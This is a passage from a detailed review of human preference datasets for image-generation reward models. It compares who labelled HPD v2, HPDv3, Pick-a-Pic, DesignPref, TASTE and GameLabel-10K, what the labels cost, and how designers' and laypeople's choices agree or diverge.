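The supplement also prints two sample voting records, with average voting times of 5.7 and 9.6 seconds. The fastest voters took about one second. Only one of nine voters in one record and three of nineteen in the other had a measured ability score, although according to the paper everyone had to pass the entry test. The records also describe voters as deciding whether an image was real or synthetic, rather than which image they preferred. Two records are too few to discredit a dataset of more than a million pairs,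 but they make it harder to know exactly what the votes mean.

The HPSv3 reward model was also trained on labels from people other than these annotators. Of the 1.52 million pairs in its training data, 652,000 come from the new annotation. Another 350,000 come from Pick-a-Pic and 150,000 from choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, so users supplied about a third of the total. The rest come from ImageReward and a filtered part of HPD v2. The success or failure of HPSv3 therefore cannot be attributed to any one kind of annotator.

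Zhou (2024) recruited the annotators for *GameLabel-10K* from players of Armchair Commander, a historical strategy game for phones. Players could label images instead of watching an advertisement, and they earned in-game currency for accuracy. Zhou used a slideshow to instruct them to choose the image that best matched the prompt. He mixed in check pairs, in which one image came from an entirely different prompt, and removed players who did badly on them. In three weeks, 188 players supplied just under 10,000 usable labels, and 16 of them did nearly half the labelling.

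Weighted by the number of labels each player gave, average accuracy on the check pairs was 83%. Those pairs have an obvious answer, so most of the errors were probably due to inattention. If players answered correctly whenever they looked and guessed otherwise, they guessed about a third of the time. Zhou suspects that many did not read the prompt closely. Players also struggled with obscure historical figures and unfamiliar art styles.

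Annotators' motivation affects even small design choices, such as whether to allow ties. Zhou removed the tie option because some players chose it by default, even when one image was clearly better. Pick-a-Pic's users were making images for themselves, and Kirstain and colleagues found that letting them declare ties improved both engagement and agreement.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have described the same HPD v2 annotators in at least four ways. Wu and colleagues write that the annotators have no special training in art appreciation and are average annotators rather than experts, but their comparison of datasets lists them as "Expert". *HPSv3* lists them as "Annotators". Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) call them crowdworkers in *TASTE*, a dataset of professional designers' judgements.

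Other teams use the word just as loosely, for ImageReward's contract staff and for the friends and co-workers in Kirstain and colleagues' study. *HPSv3* describes its annotators as "specialist annotators", and its supplement calls them experts, although they include engineers and teachers. Their main qualification was agreeing with artists on a short test. An engineer who passes has shown similar taste to the artists on those pairs, but may not be able to explain why a composition fails or recognise a printing technique.

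Two papers describe what appear to be the same preference labels but differ on who provided them. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) describes 20 professional designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, who compared 600 pairs of app screens. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) reports the same number of people and pairs and identical agreement figures, but describes participants ranging from students who had taken one introductory design course to people whose jobs involved design-related tasks. Whether the labels are cited as the work of specialists or of a mixed group therefore depends on which paper is used.

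The first *DesignPref* paper also describes the reward models from ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and HPS v2 and v3 as products of "expert pairwise comparisons and votes", but web users supplied the Pick-a-Pic labels. Readers can therefore conclude little from a claim that a reward model learned from experts until they check what training the annotators had.

### The datasets side by side

| Dataset | Who judged | Images | Question | Votes per pair and size |
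|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues | Annotation-company staff | Stable Diffusion images | Rank from best to worst, usually putting fidelity and harmlessness before fit | One, plus an inspector; 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic, by Kirstain and colleagues | Users judging images for their own prompts | Stable Diffusion and its variants | Which do you prefer, or is it a tie? | Usually one; 583,747 training pairs |
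| HPD v2, by Wu and colleagues | 50 contract labellers without art training | Nine generators and real photographs | Rank by appeal; use the prompt for close calls | One in training, ten in the test set; 798,090 choices |
| MHP, by Zhang and colleagues | 170 crowd annotators | Nine generators | Score aesthetics, detail, fit and overall quality | Three; 918,315 pairs |
| HPDv3, from *HPSv3* | Screened general annotators and Midjourney users | 16 generators and real photographs | Which do you prefer, considering several qualities? | 9–19 for annotators, one for users; 1.17 million pairs |
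| GameLabel-10K, by Zhou | 188 mobile-game players | FLUX.1 schnell | Which best matches the prompt? | Usually one; just under 10,000 labels |
| DesignPref, by Peng and colleagues | 20 people with some design training or experience | App screens coded by two language models | Which is better, and by how much? | 20; 12,000 labels |
| TASTE, by Zhu and colleagues | Ten professional designers in two panels | Posters, logos and other graphics from four generators | Which is better on one of nine criteria? | Five; 21,600 choices |

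A large dataset can depend on fairly few people. On average, each HPD v2 labeller supplied about 16,000 comparisons, and each MHP annotator judged about 16,000 pairs. The average Pick-a-Pic user supplied about 133 comparisons. If one of the 50 HPD v2 labellers loved saturated colours, that person's taste would have about as much weight in HPD v2 as the choices of 88 average users have in Pick-a-Pic.

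Differences between two of these datasets cannot simply be attributed to their annotators. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time in ImageReward and 78.1% of the time in HPD v2, but Wu and colleagues report that agreement in HPD v2 varied with the generators being compared. It was 65.2%, almost the same as in ImageReward, for images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and 93.1% for images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator. ImageReward's test images all came from Stable Diffusion, so the choice of generators, rather than more uniform taste among HPD v2's labellers, could explain the whole gap.

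*HPSv3* reports average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPD v2, and treats the increase as evidence of better annotation. Better annotators may have contributed, but HPDv3 also includes photographs selected for their beauty. Some are paired with the output of old generators, and those pairs should be easier to judge. The prompts, instructions and methods of combining votes also changed.

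The entry test for HPDv3 comes closer to a fair comparison between artists and the public. Artists labelled the 600 test pairs, and ordinary applicants then judged samples from the same set. The applicants' answers, including those of people who failed, could show how often the public disagrees with artists about the same images. The HPSv3 team used the answers to decide which applicants to admit.

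Researchers could also compare groups within a dataset if they knew who made each choice. Pick-a-Pic has anonymised user IDs, and Zhou stored an anonymous ID for each player with the pairs that player labelled. These IDs link each person's choices but do not indicate whether the person studied design. DesignPref and TASTE also link choices to individuals, but neither includes a comparison group without design training. ImageReward's public release omits the annotators' identities, according to Zhu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues did not track them for HPD v2. HPSv3's figures for age, gender and occupation describe the team as a whole, so they cannot show which images its artists preferred.

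Rapidata keeps no personal identifiers, but it records the country and language of some voters. According to *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, about half of the votes in its full collection lack this information. Researchers can use the remaining votes to compare countries, but not to compare designers with other people.

### What a label costs

TASTE provides the clearest price for specialist labels. Its ten designers earned about $90 an hour on average. Five worked about 13 hours each and the other five about 16, for a total of 145 hours and $13,050. They made 21,600 comparisons, at about 60 cents and 24 seconds each. The comparisons alone cost slightly less, because the hours also cover training and 3,200 ratings of whether an image contained invented content. But the paper describes designers as clicking until their ranking of four images was settled. If that took five choices instead of one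 for each of the six possible pairs, each choice cost about 72 cents.

The first *DesignPref* paper implies a much lower price. Its participants were expected to judge 600 pairs in 90 minutes at $15.55 an hour, or 9 seconds and 4 cents per pair. The later paper by Peng and colleagues reports that the work took 2.5 to 4 hours, or 15 to 24 seconds and 6.5 to 10 cents per pair. Participants therefore spent nearly as long on each pair as TASTE's designers did, and most of the difference in price comes from hourly pay.

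Asking annotators for reasons costs much more than asking only for choices. Thirteen of the participants later wrote a short explanation for each of 106 disputed pairs, which took each of them 3.5 to 5 hours. At the same hourly rate, each explanation cost 51 to 73 cents, roughly as much as a choice without an explanation from a TASTE designer.

The best figures on contract labellers' pay come from Wu and colleagues, though their paper is not entirely consistent. Its checklist gives wages of 20 yuan an hour (a little under $3 in 2023) for labellers and 25 for checkers, but another part says the staff preferred not to disclose their pay. Even if all 50 labellers had worked 40 hours a week for the roughly eleven weeks of collection, their wages would have come to about 8 cents per comparison. The true figure was probably much lower, since 22 of the 57 staff worked part-time. If ranking four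 images took a minute, each of the six resulting comparisons would have cost less than one cent.

These wages leave out a good deal of testing and checking. To hire 50 labellers at a 61% acceptance rate, the team would have had to test about 82 people. At 300 groups each, they would have produced nearly 25,000 rankings, more than a fifth of the number in the finished dataset. Similarly, about 6,000 of the 16,000 answers from Zhou's players went to check pairs.

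GameLabel-10K is still by far the cheapest. Zhou estimates that the game lost about $8 in advertising revenue, or 0.08 cents for each usable label. A TASTE comparison costs about 750 times as much. Zhou's estimate excludes any indirect loss from giving away in-game currency, which Zhou could not measure reliably.

Other published rates fall between these extremes. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) paid five annotators $30 an hour to judge generated images. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates a cost of 10 to 70 cents for each preference pair from trained annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair. Those annotators compared texts, which can take longer than comparing images.

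The price per vote can be misleading when datasets collect different numbers of votes. In the two HPSv3 records, nine people spent an average of 9.6 seconds on one pair and nineteen spent an average of 5.7 seconds on the other, for totals of 86 and 109 seconds. Five TASTE designers would spend about two minutes in total on a pair. The crowd is cheaper mainly because its time costs less, partly because of where people live. If matching one specialist's accuracy takes seven lay votes, those votes would cost about 57 cents at the upper limit of HPD v2's price per vote, just below the price of one TASTE choice. At a more likely price of one cent each, they would cost seven cents.

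Some of the organisations involved have a commercial interest in these comparisons. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, who wrote *Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), work for Rapidata, which sells access to the kind of crowd they recommend. They collected more than two million votes from 144,292 people and present the method as fast, low-cost and representative. Sessions of up to three preference votes took 12.5 seconds on average, partly because voters did not see the prompt and so had less to assess. Contra, a professional network for designers and other creative workers, would instead gain if developers concluded that they need designers' judgement. It supplied the designers for TASTE, and three of the paper's six authors work there.

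Specialist labels are expensive for a university team but not necessarily for a company training a large generator. In Ban and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit from preference data came from the first 100,000 votes. At TASTE's rates, 100,000 single judgements from designers would cost about $60,000 and take around 670 hours, less than 17 full-time weeks for one person. Having five designers judge every pair would cost about $300,000. Millions of designer labels would be much harder to afford, and at that scale there is a clear advantage to collecting labels from users as they make images for themselves.

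## How trained and untrained viewers judge images

Paying designers' rates makes sense only if designers would choose different images from general annotators. Psychologists have long compared how trained and untrained people judge the same art. In *Beauty in the Eye of Expert and Nonexpert Beholders*, for example, Hekkert and Van Wieringen (1996) had art experts and interested non-experts rate the same works by young artists for originality, craftsmanship and quality. Few studies have made this comparison with images from text-to-image models, and several of those asked people to spot the machine-made picture rather than pick the better one.

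### Experts and novices looking at the same art

*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* (van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher, 2015) compared 20 art experts (artists, art teachers and students, and museum workers) with 40 people who had no particular background in art. In the laboratory, each person rated 50 abstract works and 25 portraits on scales from 1 to 7. Experts gave higher average ratings for beauty (4.3 against 3.8) and liking (4.1 against 3.6). Expertise accounted for about 17% of the variation between people on each of these two scales. The groups did not differ significantly in how happy or excited the works made them feel.

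A gap between experts' and novices' average ratings is weak evidence that they would choose different images from a pair. If experts rated every picture half a point higher than novices did, both groups would choose the same image from every pair, and their labels would train the same reward model. The 2015 results are compatible with such a uniform difference, since the gap did not differ significantly between portraits and abstract works.

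Other studies find that training changes which pictures viewers rate highest. Van Paasschen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which novices rated representational paintings above abstract ones and coloured versions above black-and-white ones. Art experts showed neither preference. Graphic design students, who had practical visual training, shared the novices' preferences. Developers who want specialist labels often hire designers, so findings about art experts may not apply to those designers.

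*Effects of tattoos on the aesthetic appreciation of human stimuli* (2024) reviews earlier findings that experts tend to prefer more complex art and find asymmetry more beautiful than non-experts do. PsyPost reports a study in which laypeople preferred artworks with more attractive faces, while art experts preferred those with less attractive faces. If that holds for generated portraits, which are a very common request, labels from art experts and from the public would push a generator in opposite directions. The study's researchers warn that they tested only facial beauty.

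The sharpest split appears in *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions* (2024), in which four groups with different levels of expertise rated the same compositions. The beauty ratings of the two least expert groups correlated with each other at 0.89, but the experts' ratings were essentially uncorrelated with either group's (−0.10 and −0.07).

The experts barely agreed with one another about beauty. Their intraclass correlation was 0.038, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average rating of people who share no standard will correlate weakly with most other ratings, so the beauty ratings are poor evidence that experts and other people find different images beautiful. The creativity ratings are better evidence of a real difference. The experts agreed moderately about creativity, at 0.485, yet their ratings correlated at −0.17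 and −0.15 with those of the two least expert groups. These experts therefore seem to have shared a standard of creativity that untrained people did not hold, but no common standard of beauty. A developer would probably get more consistent labels by asking them which image was more creative than by asking which was more beautiful.

Discussion among specialists can hide such disagreement. In *Assessment of aesthetic quality of artworks by expert observers*, Hekkert and van Wieringen compared the average scores of four to six art experts with the verdicts the same experts reached after talking. The joint verdict often matched the original view of only one expert. Developers who use panels would do better to record each person's vote before any discussion.

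### The thin evidence on generated images

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to the comparison developers need. The study compared 50 professional artists, averaging 22 years' experience, with 49 laypeople of similar education and language backgrounds. Participants saw a reference image and wrote a prompt of up to 30 words, either to copy the image or to depart from it as far as possible. A fast version of Stable Diffusion then made four variants, and the participant chose the one that best met the goal. Artists and laypeople did not differ detectably in how well they chose (p = 0.71).

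That null result is weak evidence that training makes no difference. The four variants were very similar, with an average similarity of 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other, on a scale where 1 means identical. The study also scored each choice by its measured distance from the reference image, so it did not test which pictures people liked.

The artists did write somewhat better prompts. Their copies were closer to the originals by 0.03 on the same similarity scale, and the images they meant to differ from the originals were further away by 0.02. An artist who labels images generated from their own prompts might therefore change both the images and the labels in a dataset.

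In *Who made the paintings* (2022), art experts liked AI-generated paintings less than paintings by artists and were less willing to buy them, while non-experts showed no preference. The study examined the effect of stated authorship, so the experts may have been reacting to that information rather than the picture. Both images in a preference pair usually come from a generator, so a general dislike of AI art would cancel out unless specialists marked down whichever image looked more machine-made.

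Whether training helps people recognise AI-generated images is unclear. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) reports that professional artists look for inconsistent technique and flaws of logic or composition, but its 13 experts were artists already known for their experience at identifying AI images. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) tested 356 people with three levels of art education on six pairs of pictures, each a historical painting and an AI counterpart. Participants identified the AI picture 54.9% of the time, and only the middle group, with some art background, did significantly better than chance. In two pairs, most people (60% and 67%) mistook the human painting for the AI one. The groups did not differ significantly in which details, such as faces and hands, they said they relied on most. Six pairs is a small test, and people who can identify an AI image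 may still prefer it.

Some evidence suggests that annotators can agree on visible defects without special training. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) had people mark faulty regions in generated images with minimal instructions. They consistently marked clear defects but differed over marginal ones, such as compression artefacts and reflections. For questions that require knowledge of a subject, the same study gave annotators reference images so they could answer by visual comparison. For instance, a lay annotator who has never heard of linocut could compare a generated print with several real ones. Reference images could replace some specialist labour where the specialist's advantage is knowing what something should look like.

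### Twenty designers and 600 pairs

If specialists shared a standard, a developer could learn it from a few of them. DesignPref, the dataset of app screens by Peng and colleagues, gives a detailed picture of how far designers agree. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code for mobile screens to match 100 descriptions, with four screens per description and therefore six possible pairs. Each of the 20 designers judged all 600 pairs and had to say whether one screen was "better" or "much better", with no option to declare a tie. (As noted earlier, the two papers that describe these labels differ on how much training the participants had.)

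Two designers chose the same screen in 62.4% of comparisons on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.248. Agreement would be roughly the same if the 20 designers split 15 to 5 on every pair of screens. They were clearly not choosing at random. Peng and colleagues report very high disagreement on 28.5% of pairs, which appears to mean a split of 12 to 8 or closer. Random choices would produce a split that close on about 74% of pairs.

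Designers agreed much less on how strongly they preferred a screen. With four possible answers, two designers gave the same one 38.6% of the time, and alpha fell to 0.104. Some of this disagreement reflects how people use the words. One designer chose "much better" about once in 600 judgements, while another chose it 94% of the time. A developer who gave strong preferences extra weight without correcting for this would mostly be favouring people who tend to choose strong ratings.

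Designers agreed much more on some types of screen than on others. Pairwise agreement was 72% on forms and between 66% and 68% on lists, phone diallers and search screens. On terms pages, camera interfaces, media players and login screens it was only 54% to 57%, close to chance. Designers also expressed stronger preferences on the types of screen where they agreed more (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types). Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more on structured layouts with a clear main action and less on visually complex screens. That fits the results for forms and media players, but terms pages and login screens aren't complex. Perhaps these screens leave so little room for mistakes that designers choose between them mostly by taste.

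To find out why designers disagreed, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 group by theme the explanations that designers wrote for 106 disputed pairs, where the original vote was tied or split 11 to 9. Designers mostly cited the same broad concerns, including readability, clear controls, a modern look and good contrast. They often wanted opposite things from them:

- Some wanted a calm screen with few options, while others preferred a dense one that showed more information at once.
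- Some found light, neutral colours legible and trustworthy. Others found dark or saturated colours more premium or expressive.
- Some liked large photographs and illustrations for their warmth. Others thought decoration distracted from the task.
- Some wanted one prominent button, while others thought such a screen lacked features.

These explanations should be read with some caution, because the designers saw their earlier choices before justifying them. Still, most of the stated conflicts are about what a screen should be like, so closer inspection could not settle them.

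DesignPref provides limited evidence about text-to-image models because its images were made with code, which produces sharp lettering and clean edges. Image generators, by contrast, make errors of anatomy, lighting and spelling, and designers may well agree more about those errors than about login screens. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether designers agree with one another more than other people would.

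### Where professionals converge

*The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart for generated pictures. It draws on about 15,000 judgements from 28 professionals in 13 countries, all members of Contra, the creative network that also supplied TASTE's designers. They made 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments, although the released files list only 3,174 pairwise choices. The benchmark covers advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. Only the two image categories test image generators, including GPT Image 1.5, Seedream 4.5 and versions of FLUX.2.

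The benchmark divides each kind of work into three phases. In ideation, professionals look for a promising direction; in mockup, they develop it; in refinement, they ask for specific corrections to a nearly finished design. For each prompt, evaluators compared every pair of outputs from four models and explained their preferences. They then rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal.

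Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Five evaluators ranking at random would produce an average W of 0.2, so the figures make agreement look stronger than it is. The average rank correlation between two evaluators is more intuitive, and for five people it equals (5W − 1)/4.

| Work and phase | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two evaluators |
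|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, ideation | 0.345 | 0.18 |
| Advertising images, mockup | 0.436 | 0.30 |
| Advertising images, refinement | 0.549 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages, ideation | 0.484 | 0.36 |
| Landing pages, mockup | 0.293 | 0.12 |
| Landing pages, refinement | 0.333 | 0.17 |

For advertising images, agreement among evaluators rose as the work became more specific. Typography made up 3% of the topics they mentioned in ideation and about 34% in refinement, and people can agree relatively easily that lettering is illegible. For landing pages, agreement fell after ideation. By refinement, all four models made acceptable pages, and evaluators increasingly explained their rankings by personal preference.

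Hopkins and colleagues found that evaluators across the benchmark agreed more on prompt adherence than on visual appeal. One advertising image from FLUX.2 received visual appeal scores from 1 to 4. One evaluator called it "editorial and stylish", and another thought it looked cheap. The researchers infer from the comments that professionals first ask whether an image is usable, then how well it follows the prompt, and use visual appeal to choose between images that are otherwise close.

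The evidence for this account is fairly fragile. Each combination of domain and phase involved only about five evaluators and six prompts. Hopkins and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha for each model separately, and in the two image categories it ranges from −0.13 to 0.77 with no obvious pattern across phases. For brand images, alpha was lowest for the best-rated model in all three phases. This would be expected if professionals agree about failures but differ about successes, but the pattern does not appear in advertising images. When most ratings are high, the reduced variation also lowers alpha by itself.

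### Would the same designer choose the same image again?

Hopkins and colleagues go further and claim that professional disagreement in creative fields reflects real differences in taste rather than measurement error. The evaluators' comments make this plausible, since one described choosing by "personal opinion and taste" and others gave coherent reasons for opposite views. But the same person can also give equally good reasons for opposite choices a week apart. Each evaluator in the benchmark judged each pairing only once, so the data cannot show whether their choices were stable.

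As with lay annotators, only repeat judgements could show whether designers disagree because their tastes differ or because their own choices are inconsistent. Ideally, they would judge each pair again after a delay, with the images' positions swapped. If DesignPref's designers repeated their own choices only about 62% of the time, as often as two of them agreed, inconsistency would explain all the disagreement. If they repeated them 85% of the time, chance-corrected agreement would be 0.70 within a person and 0.25 between people, so shared taste would account for only about a third of what was stable in their choices. Peng and colleagues did not measure this, but they saw designers change their answers while deciding, which suggests that uncertainty explains part of the disagreement.

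In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018), people rated the same unfamiliar faces twice. Their two sets of gender ratings correlated at 0.87, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79, so nearly everything stable in the ratings was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, so personal standards may have mattered much more.

The best comparable figures for aesthetic judgement come from *XPASS-Vis*. Its 129 annotators rated paintings, fashion photographs and landscape videos, and saw 12 items of each kind twice. Their first and second ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59, while agreement between different people was 0.19 to 0.24. Dividing the agreement between people by the correlation between repeat ratings suggests that people shared between a third and two-fifths of their stable judgement, and the rest was personal. This probably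 overstates personal taste somewhat, because measured agreement falls when some people rate more generously than others, which would not affect a choice between two images. The dataset also leaves out some of the least consistent annotators.

These results make it likely that professionals also have real differences in taste, but only eight of the 129 annotators had formal art education. Trained people may be more consistent than others, in which case more of their disagreement would reflect taste. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (2020) describes a study in which experts were far more consistent than laypeople when they judged the complexity of the same artwork twice. But judging complexity is different from stating a preference, and generated images may be harder to judge. Three specialists in art history and visual semiotics, preparing to rate such images for *How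 Good Is the Machine at the Imitation Game?* (2025), found that rating them one at a time gave largely inconsistent results, so they rated groups of twenty instead.

Psychologists use the beholder index to measure how much of people's stable judgement comes from personal rather than shared taste. Above 0.5, personal taste outweighs shared taste. *Warm, lively, rough?* (2020) calculated the index for art history students and laypeople who judged the same artworks, but notes that comparisons between the groups are only descriptive because the index has no satisfactory standard error.

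### Learning one person's taste

If designers' tastes are stable and differ from one another, a model trained on one designer should predict that person's choices better than a model trained on many. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, a model that scores screenshots of interfaces. They trained one version for each designer on 360 of that person's judgements, and another on all 7,200 judgements from the 20 designers. They tested every version on 120 new pairs per designer.

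| Version of UIClip | Training judgements | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, using strength of preference | 360 from one designer | 60.16% |
| Personal, using only the choice | 360 from one designer | 57.24% |
| Pooled, using strength of preference | 7,200 from all designers | 57.45% |
| Pooled, using strength of preference | 360 drawn from all designers | 56.73% |
| No training on DesignPref | None | 55.07% |

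The personal models beat the pooled one with a twentieth of the data. The advantage is small, about 65 of 2,400 test judgements, and appears only when the personal models learn how strongly each designer preferred a screen. GPT-5 predicted the choices correctly 58.89% of the time after seeing eight examples from the same designer, 57.62% with pooled examples and 57.70% with none.

All these models also predict poorly in absolute terms. Another designer picked at random would match a given designer's choice 62.4% of the time, which is better than the best personal model. The panel's majority label would do better still, since the agreement figure implies that it matches the average designer's choice on between 64% and 77% of pairs. So the pooled model scored 57% mostly because it had not learned what designers have in common. The experiment supports personal models over this pooled model,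 but it does not show that designers have nothing in common worth learning.

Newer work combines the two approaches. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) starts from what most people like and then adjusts for the individual. Existing vision-language models turn each picture into 390 numbers that describe it, and the method represents each rater's taste as a set of weights on those numbers. Data from other raters supply the average weights and show how people typically differ from them. A new person's ratings then move the estimate away from the average, mainly in the ways other people are known to vary.

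A simplified example with one weight shows how this works. Suppose the average person adds one point for each unit of colour saturation, and this prior knowledge counts for as much as four ratings. A new user's own ratings suggest that they subtract a point. After n ratings, the estimate is

(4 × 1 + n × (−1)) / (4 + n).

After one rating it is 0.6, still close to the crowd. After ten it is −0.43, and after 100 it is −0.92. One odd rating therefore has little effect, but the method can detect an unusual taste fairly quickly.

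Jadhav and colleagues used correlation to test how well the predicted scores ranked pictures that a person had not yet rated. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| Ratings from the person | Photographs | Photographs, raters least like the crowd | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.457 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| 100 | 0.676 | 0.524 | 0.627 |

For photographs, the crowd's taste accounted for most of the predictive accuracy, and even 100 personal ratings added little for a typical rater. For artworks, ten personal ratings made a substantial difference. But ten ratings were not enough without information from other raters, when the correlation was 0.325 for photographs and 0.265 for artworks. The pictures were real photographs and artworks, so the balance between shared and personal taste is uncertain for generated images. Requests for ordinary photographic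 scenes might follow the results for photographs, and requests for illustrations or paintings might be closer to those for artworks.

These results weaken the case for treating specialists' labels as a single, better standard. A panel's average depends on who sits on it, especially where taste matters most. Suppose a developer hires two panels of five designers each from a pool like DesignPref's and takes a majority vote in each. If every pair of screens of a given type splits the pool in the same proportion, the two panels would choose the same screen about 93% of the time for forms but only about 65% for login screens. Reward models trained on the two panels' choices would then learn somewhat different tastes, though the developer could truthfully describe both as trained on professional designers' labels.

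Developers could instead ask designers to predict what other people will like. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016) asked half its participants how much others would like each picture, rather than how much they liked it themselves. This instruction had a weaker effect for abstract art than for faces, probably because people have a clearer idea of what others find attractive in a face. Designers might therefore find it hardest to set aside their own taste for the images on which tastes differ most.

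## Whether one group's labels predict another group's choices

If designers and the public want the same things from a generated image, one group's labels should predict the other group's choices about as well as they predict choices within the group. Two research teams reach nearly opposite conclusions about whose labels to use. Kirstain and colleagues built the Pick-a-Pic dataset from users' choices, and advise developers to learn from users instead of expert annotators. Zhu and colleagues built the TASTE dataset from professional designers' choices, and report that reward models trained on other people's labels can barely predict the designers' choices. The evidence for both conclusions is indirect, because neither team had designers and untrained people judge the same images.

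### Outsiders and the person who wrote the prompt

Pick-a-Pic dates from 2023, and its images came from generators that are now old: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early versions of Stable Diffusion XL. Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users signed in with a Gmail or Discord account and could at first make up to 1,000 judgements each, a limit the team later raised. The team banned anyone who chose implausibly fast or ran several copies of the site at once. The 6,394 users made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts, but the training set includes choices from only 4,375 of them.

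Some prompts account for far more of the data than others. The supplement to *HPSv3* says that Pick-a-Pic and similar datasets often have more than 100 images for one prompt, and that this can harm training. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt appeared.

PickScore is a tuned version of CLIP-H, a network that had learned to match images with captions. It turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, and the score rises as the lists become more alike. The test used 500 held-out pairs of images, each for a prompt by a different user. A judge earned one point for giving the same answer as the user, half a point if only one of them declared a tie, and nothing otherwise.

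| Judge | Match with users' choices |
|---|---|
| Chance | 56.8% |
| Aesthetics predictor that ignores the prompt | 56.8% |
| CLIP-H before tuning | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS, the forerunner of HPS v2 | 66.7% |
| Outside human judges | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

The chance score is above 50% because ties earn points. Calling every pair a tie would earn exactly 56.8% if users had declared ties on 68 of the 500 pairs, which is probably where the chance figure comes from. In that case, the outside judges chose the user's preferred image on roughly 71% of the pairs where the user had a preference.

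PickScore beat the human judges by about 12 of the 500 pairs, a result Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. Each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so the order could easily reverse on another 500 pairs. The model also had an advantage, because the team used separate data to tune how readily it declared a tie, while the judges had to guess how often users did so.

Kirstain and colleagues conclude from this result that anyone collecting preferences should use real users rather than expert annotators. But their "experts" were the friends and colleagues mentioned earlier, who did not know what the user had in mind. The test compares people who wrote a prompt with people who did not, so it provides little evidence about the effect of visual training. A professional illustrator might have done much better than the friends, but perhaps only if the illustrator knew the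 user's purpose.

The result is consistent with the idea that prompt writers know something that nobody else does, but it doesn't measure how much that knowledge matters. PickScore had the same prompt and images as the outside judges and no access to what the user had in mind, so any advantage came from having learned what users usually like. Measuring the effect of the user's knowledge would also require knowing how often two outsiders chose the same image, which the paper does not report. If outsiders agreed with each other on 80% of the decided pairs but with the user on only 71%, the user was probably responding to something that outsiders could not see. If both rates were 71%, the user's choice was no harder to predict than anyone else's.

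Comparing the two older reward models gives more direct evidence about whose labels to use. HPS was trained on about 25,000 choices by users of Stability AI's Discord channel, and ImageReward was trained on rankings by contract staff. HPS predicted the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users considerably better than ImageReward did. Kirstain and colleagues also used 14,000 user choices to rank 45 combinations of generator and settings. The users' ranking correlated with HPS's at 0.670, ImageReward's at 0.492 and PickScore's at 0.790. This is some evidence that users' labels predict other users' choices better than contract staff's labels do. But the models also differed in size, training and source of images, and ImageReward's staff followed a guide.

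A later comparison found no such advantage. For *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several reward models on the test pairs of HPDv3, whose labels come from screened general annotators. PickScore, trained on users' choices, was right on 65.6% of the pairs, and HPS v2, trained on contract labellers' rankings, was right on 65.3%. Both models were less accurate on MMRB2, a newer benchmark, at 57.6% and 55.0% respectively.

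Individual choices are also much harder to predict than averages. Kirstain and colleagues had the outside judges rank images from three generators at three settings each, for 100 captions of ordinary photographs. PickScore's predicted win rates for the nine combinations of generator and setting had a correlation of 0.917 with the judges' win rates. A developer who wants to know only which of several generators people prefer overall may therefore get much the same answer from different kinds of annotators, even if those annotators often disagree about individual pairs of images.

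### Ten designers and nine criteria

TASTE covers graphic design: logos, posters, flyers, presentations, invitations and social media posts. Zhu and colleagues took briefs from an existing collection and gave them to four generators released between December 2025 and February 2026 (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite). The ten designers lived in eight countries and had four to ten years' experience. They read each brief for up to 20 seconds, then compared the images two at a time without knowing which generator had made them.

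The designers worked in two panels of five. One saw the purpose of each design and a description of its style, and judged mainly how the images looked. The other saw the purpose and a literal description of the layout, and judged mainly whether the images followed it. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, which gives 480 pairs per criterion.

Zhu and colleagues report agreement between designers as Kendall's tau. Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives pairwise agreement. The table shows this figure beside the share of pairs on which each scoring model chose the same image as the majority of the panel.

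| Panel and criterion | Two designers agree | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | LAION-Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: overall preference | 58.0% | 56.1% | 53.4% | 49.5% |
| Style: mood and tone | 57.4% | 59.0% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Style: visual hierarchy | 56.4% | 48.7% | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Style: colour harmony | 55.2% | 57.1% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Style: typographic craft | 56.0% | 50.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
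| Layout: overall preference | 58.2% | 57.7% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
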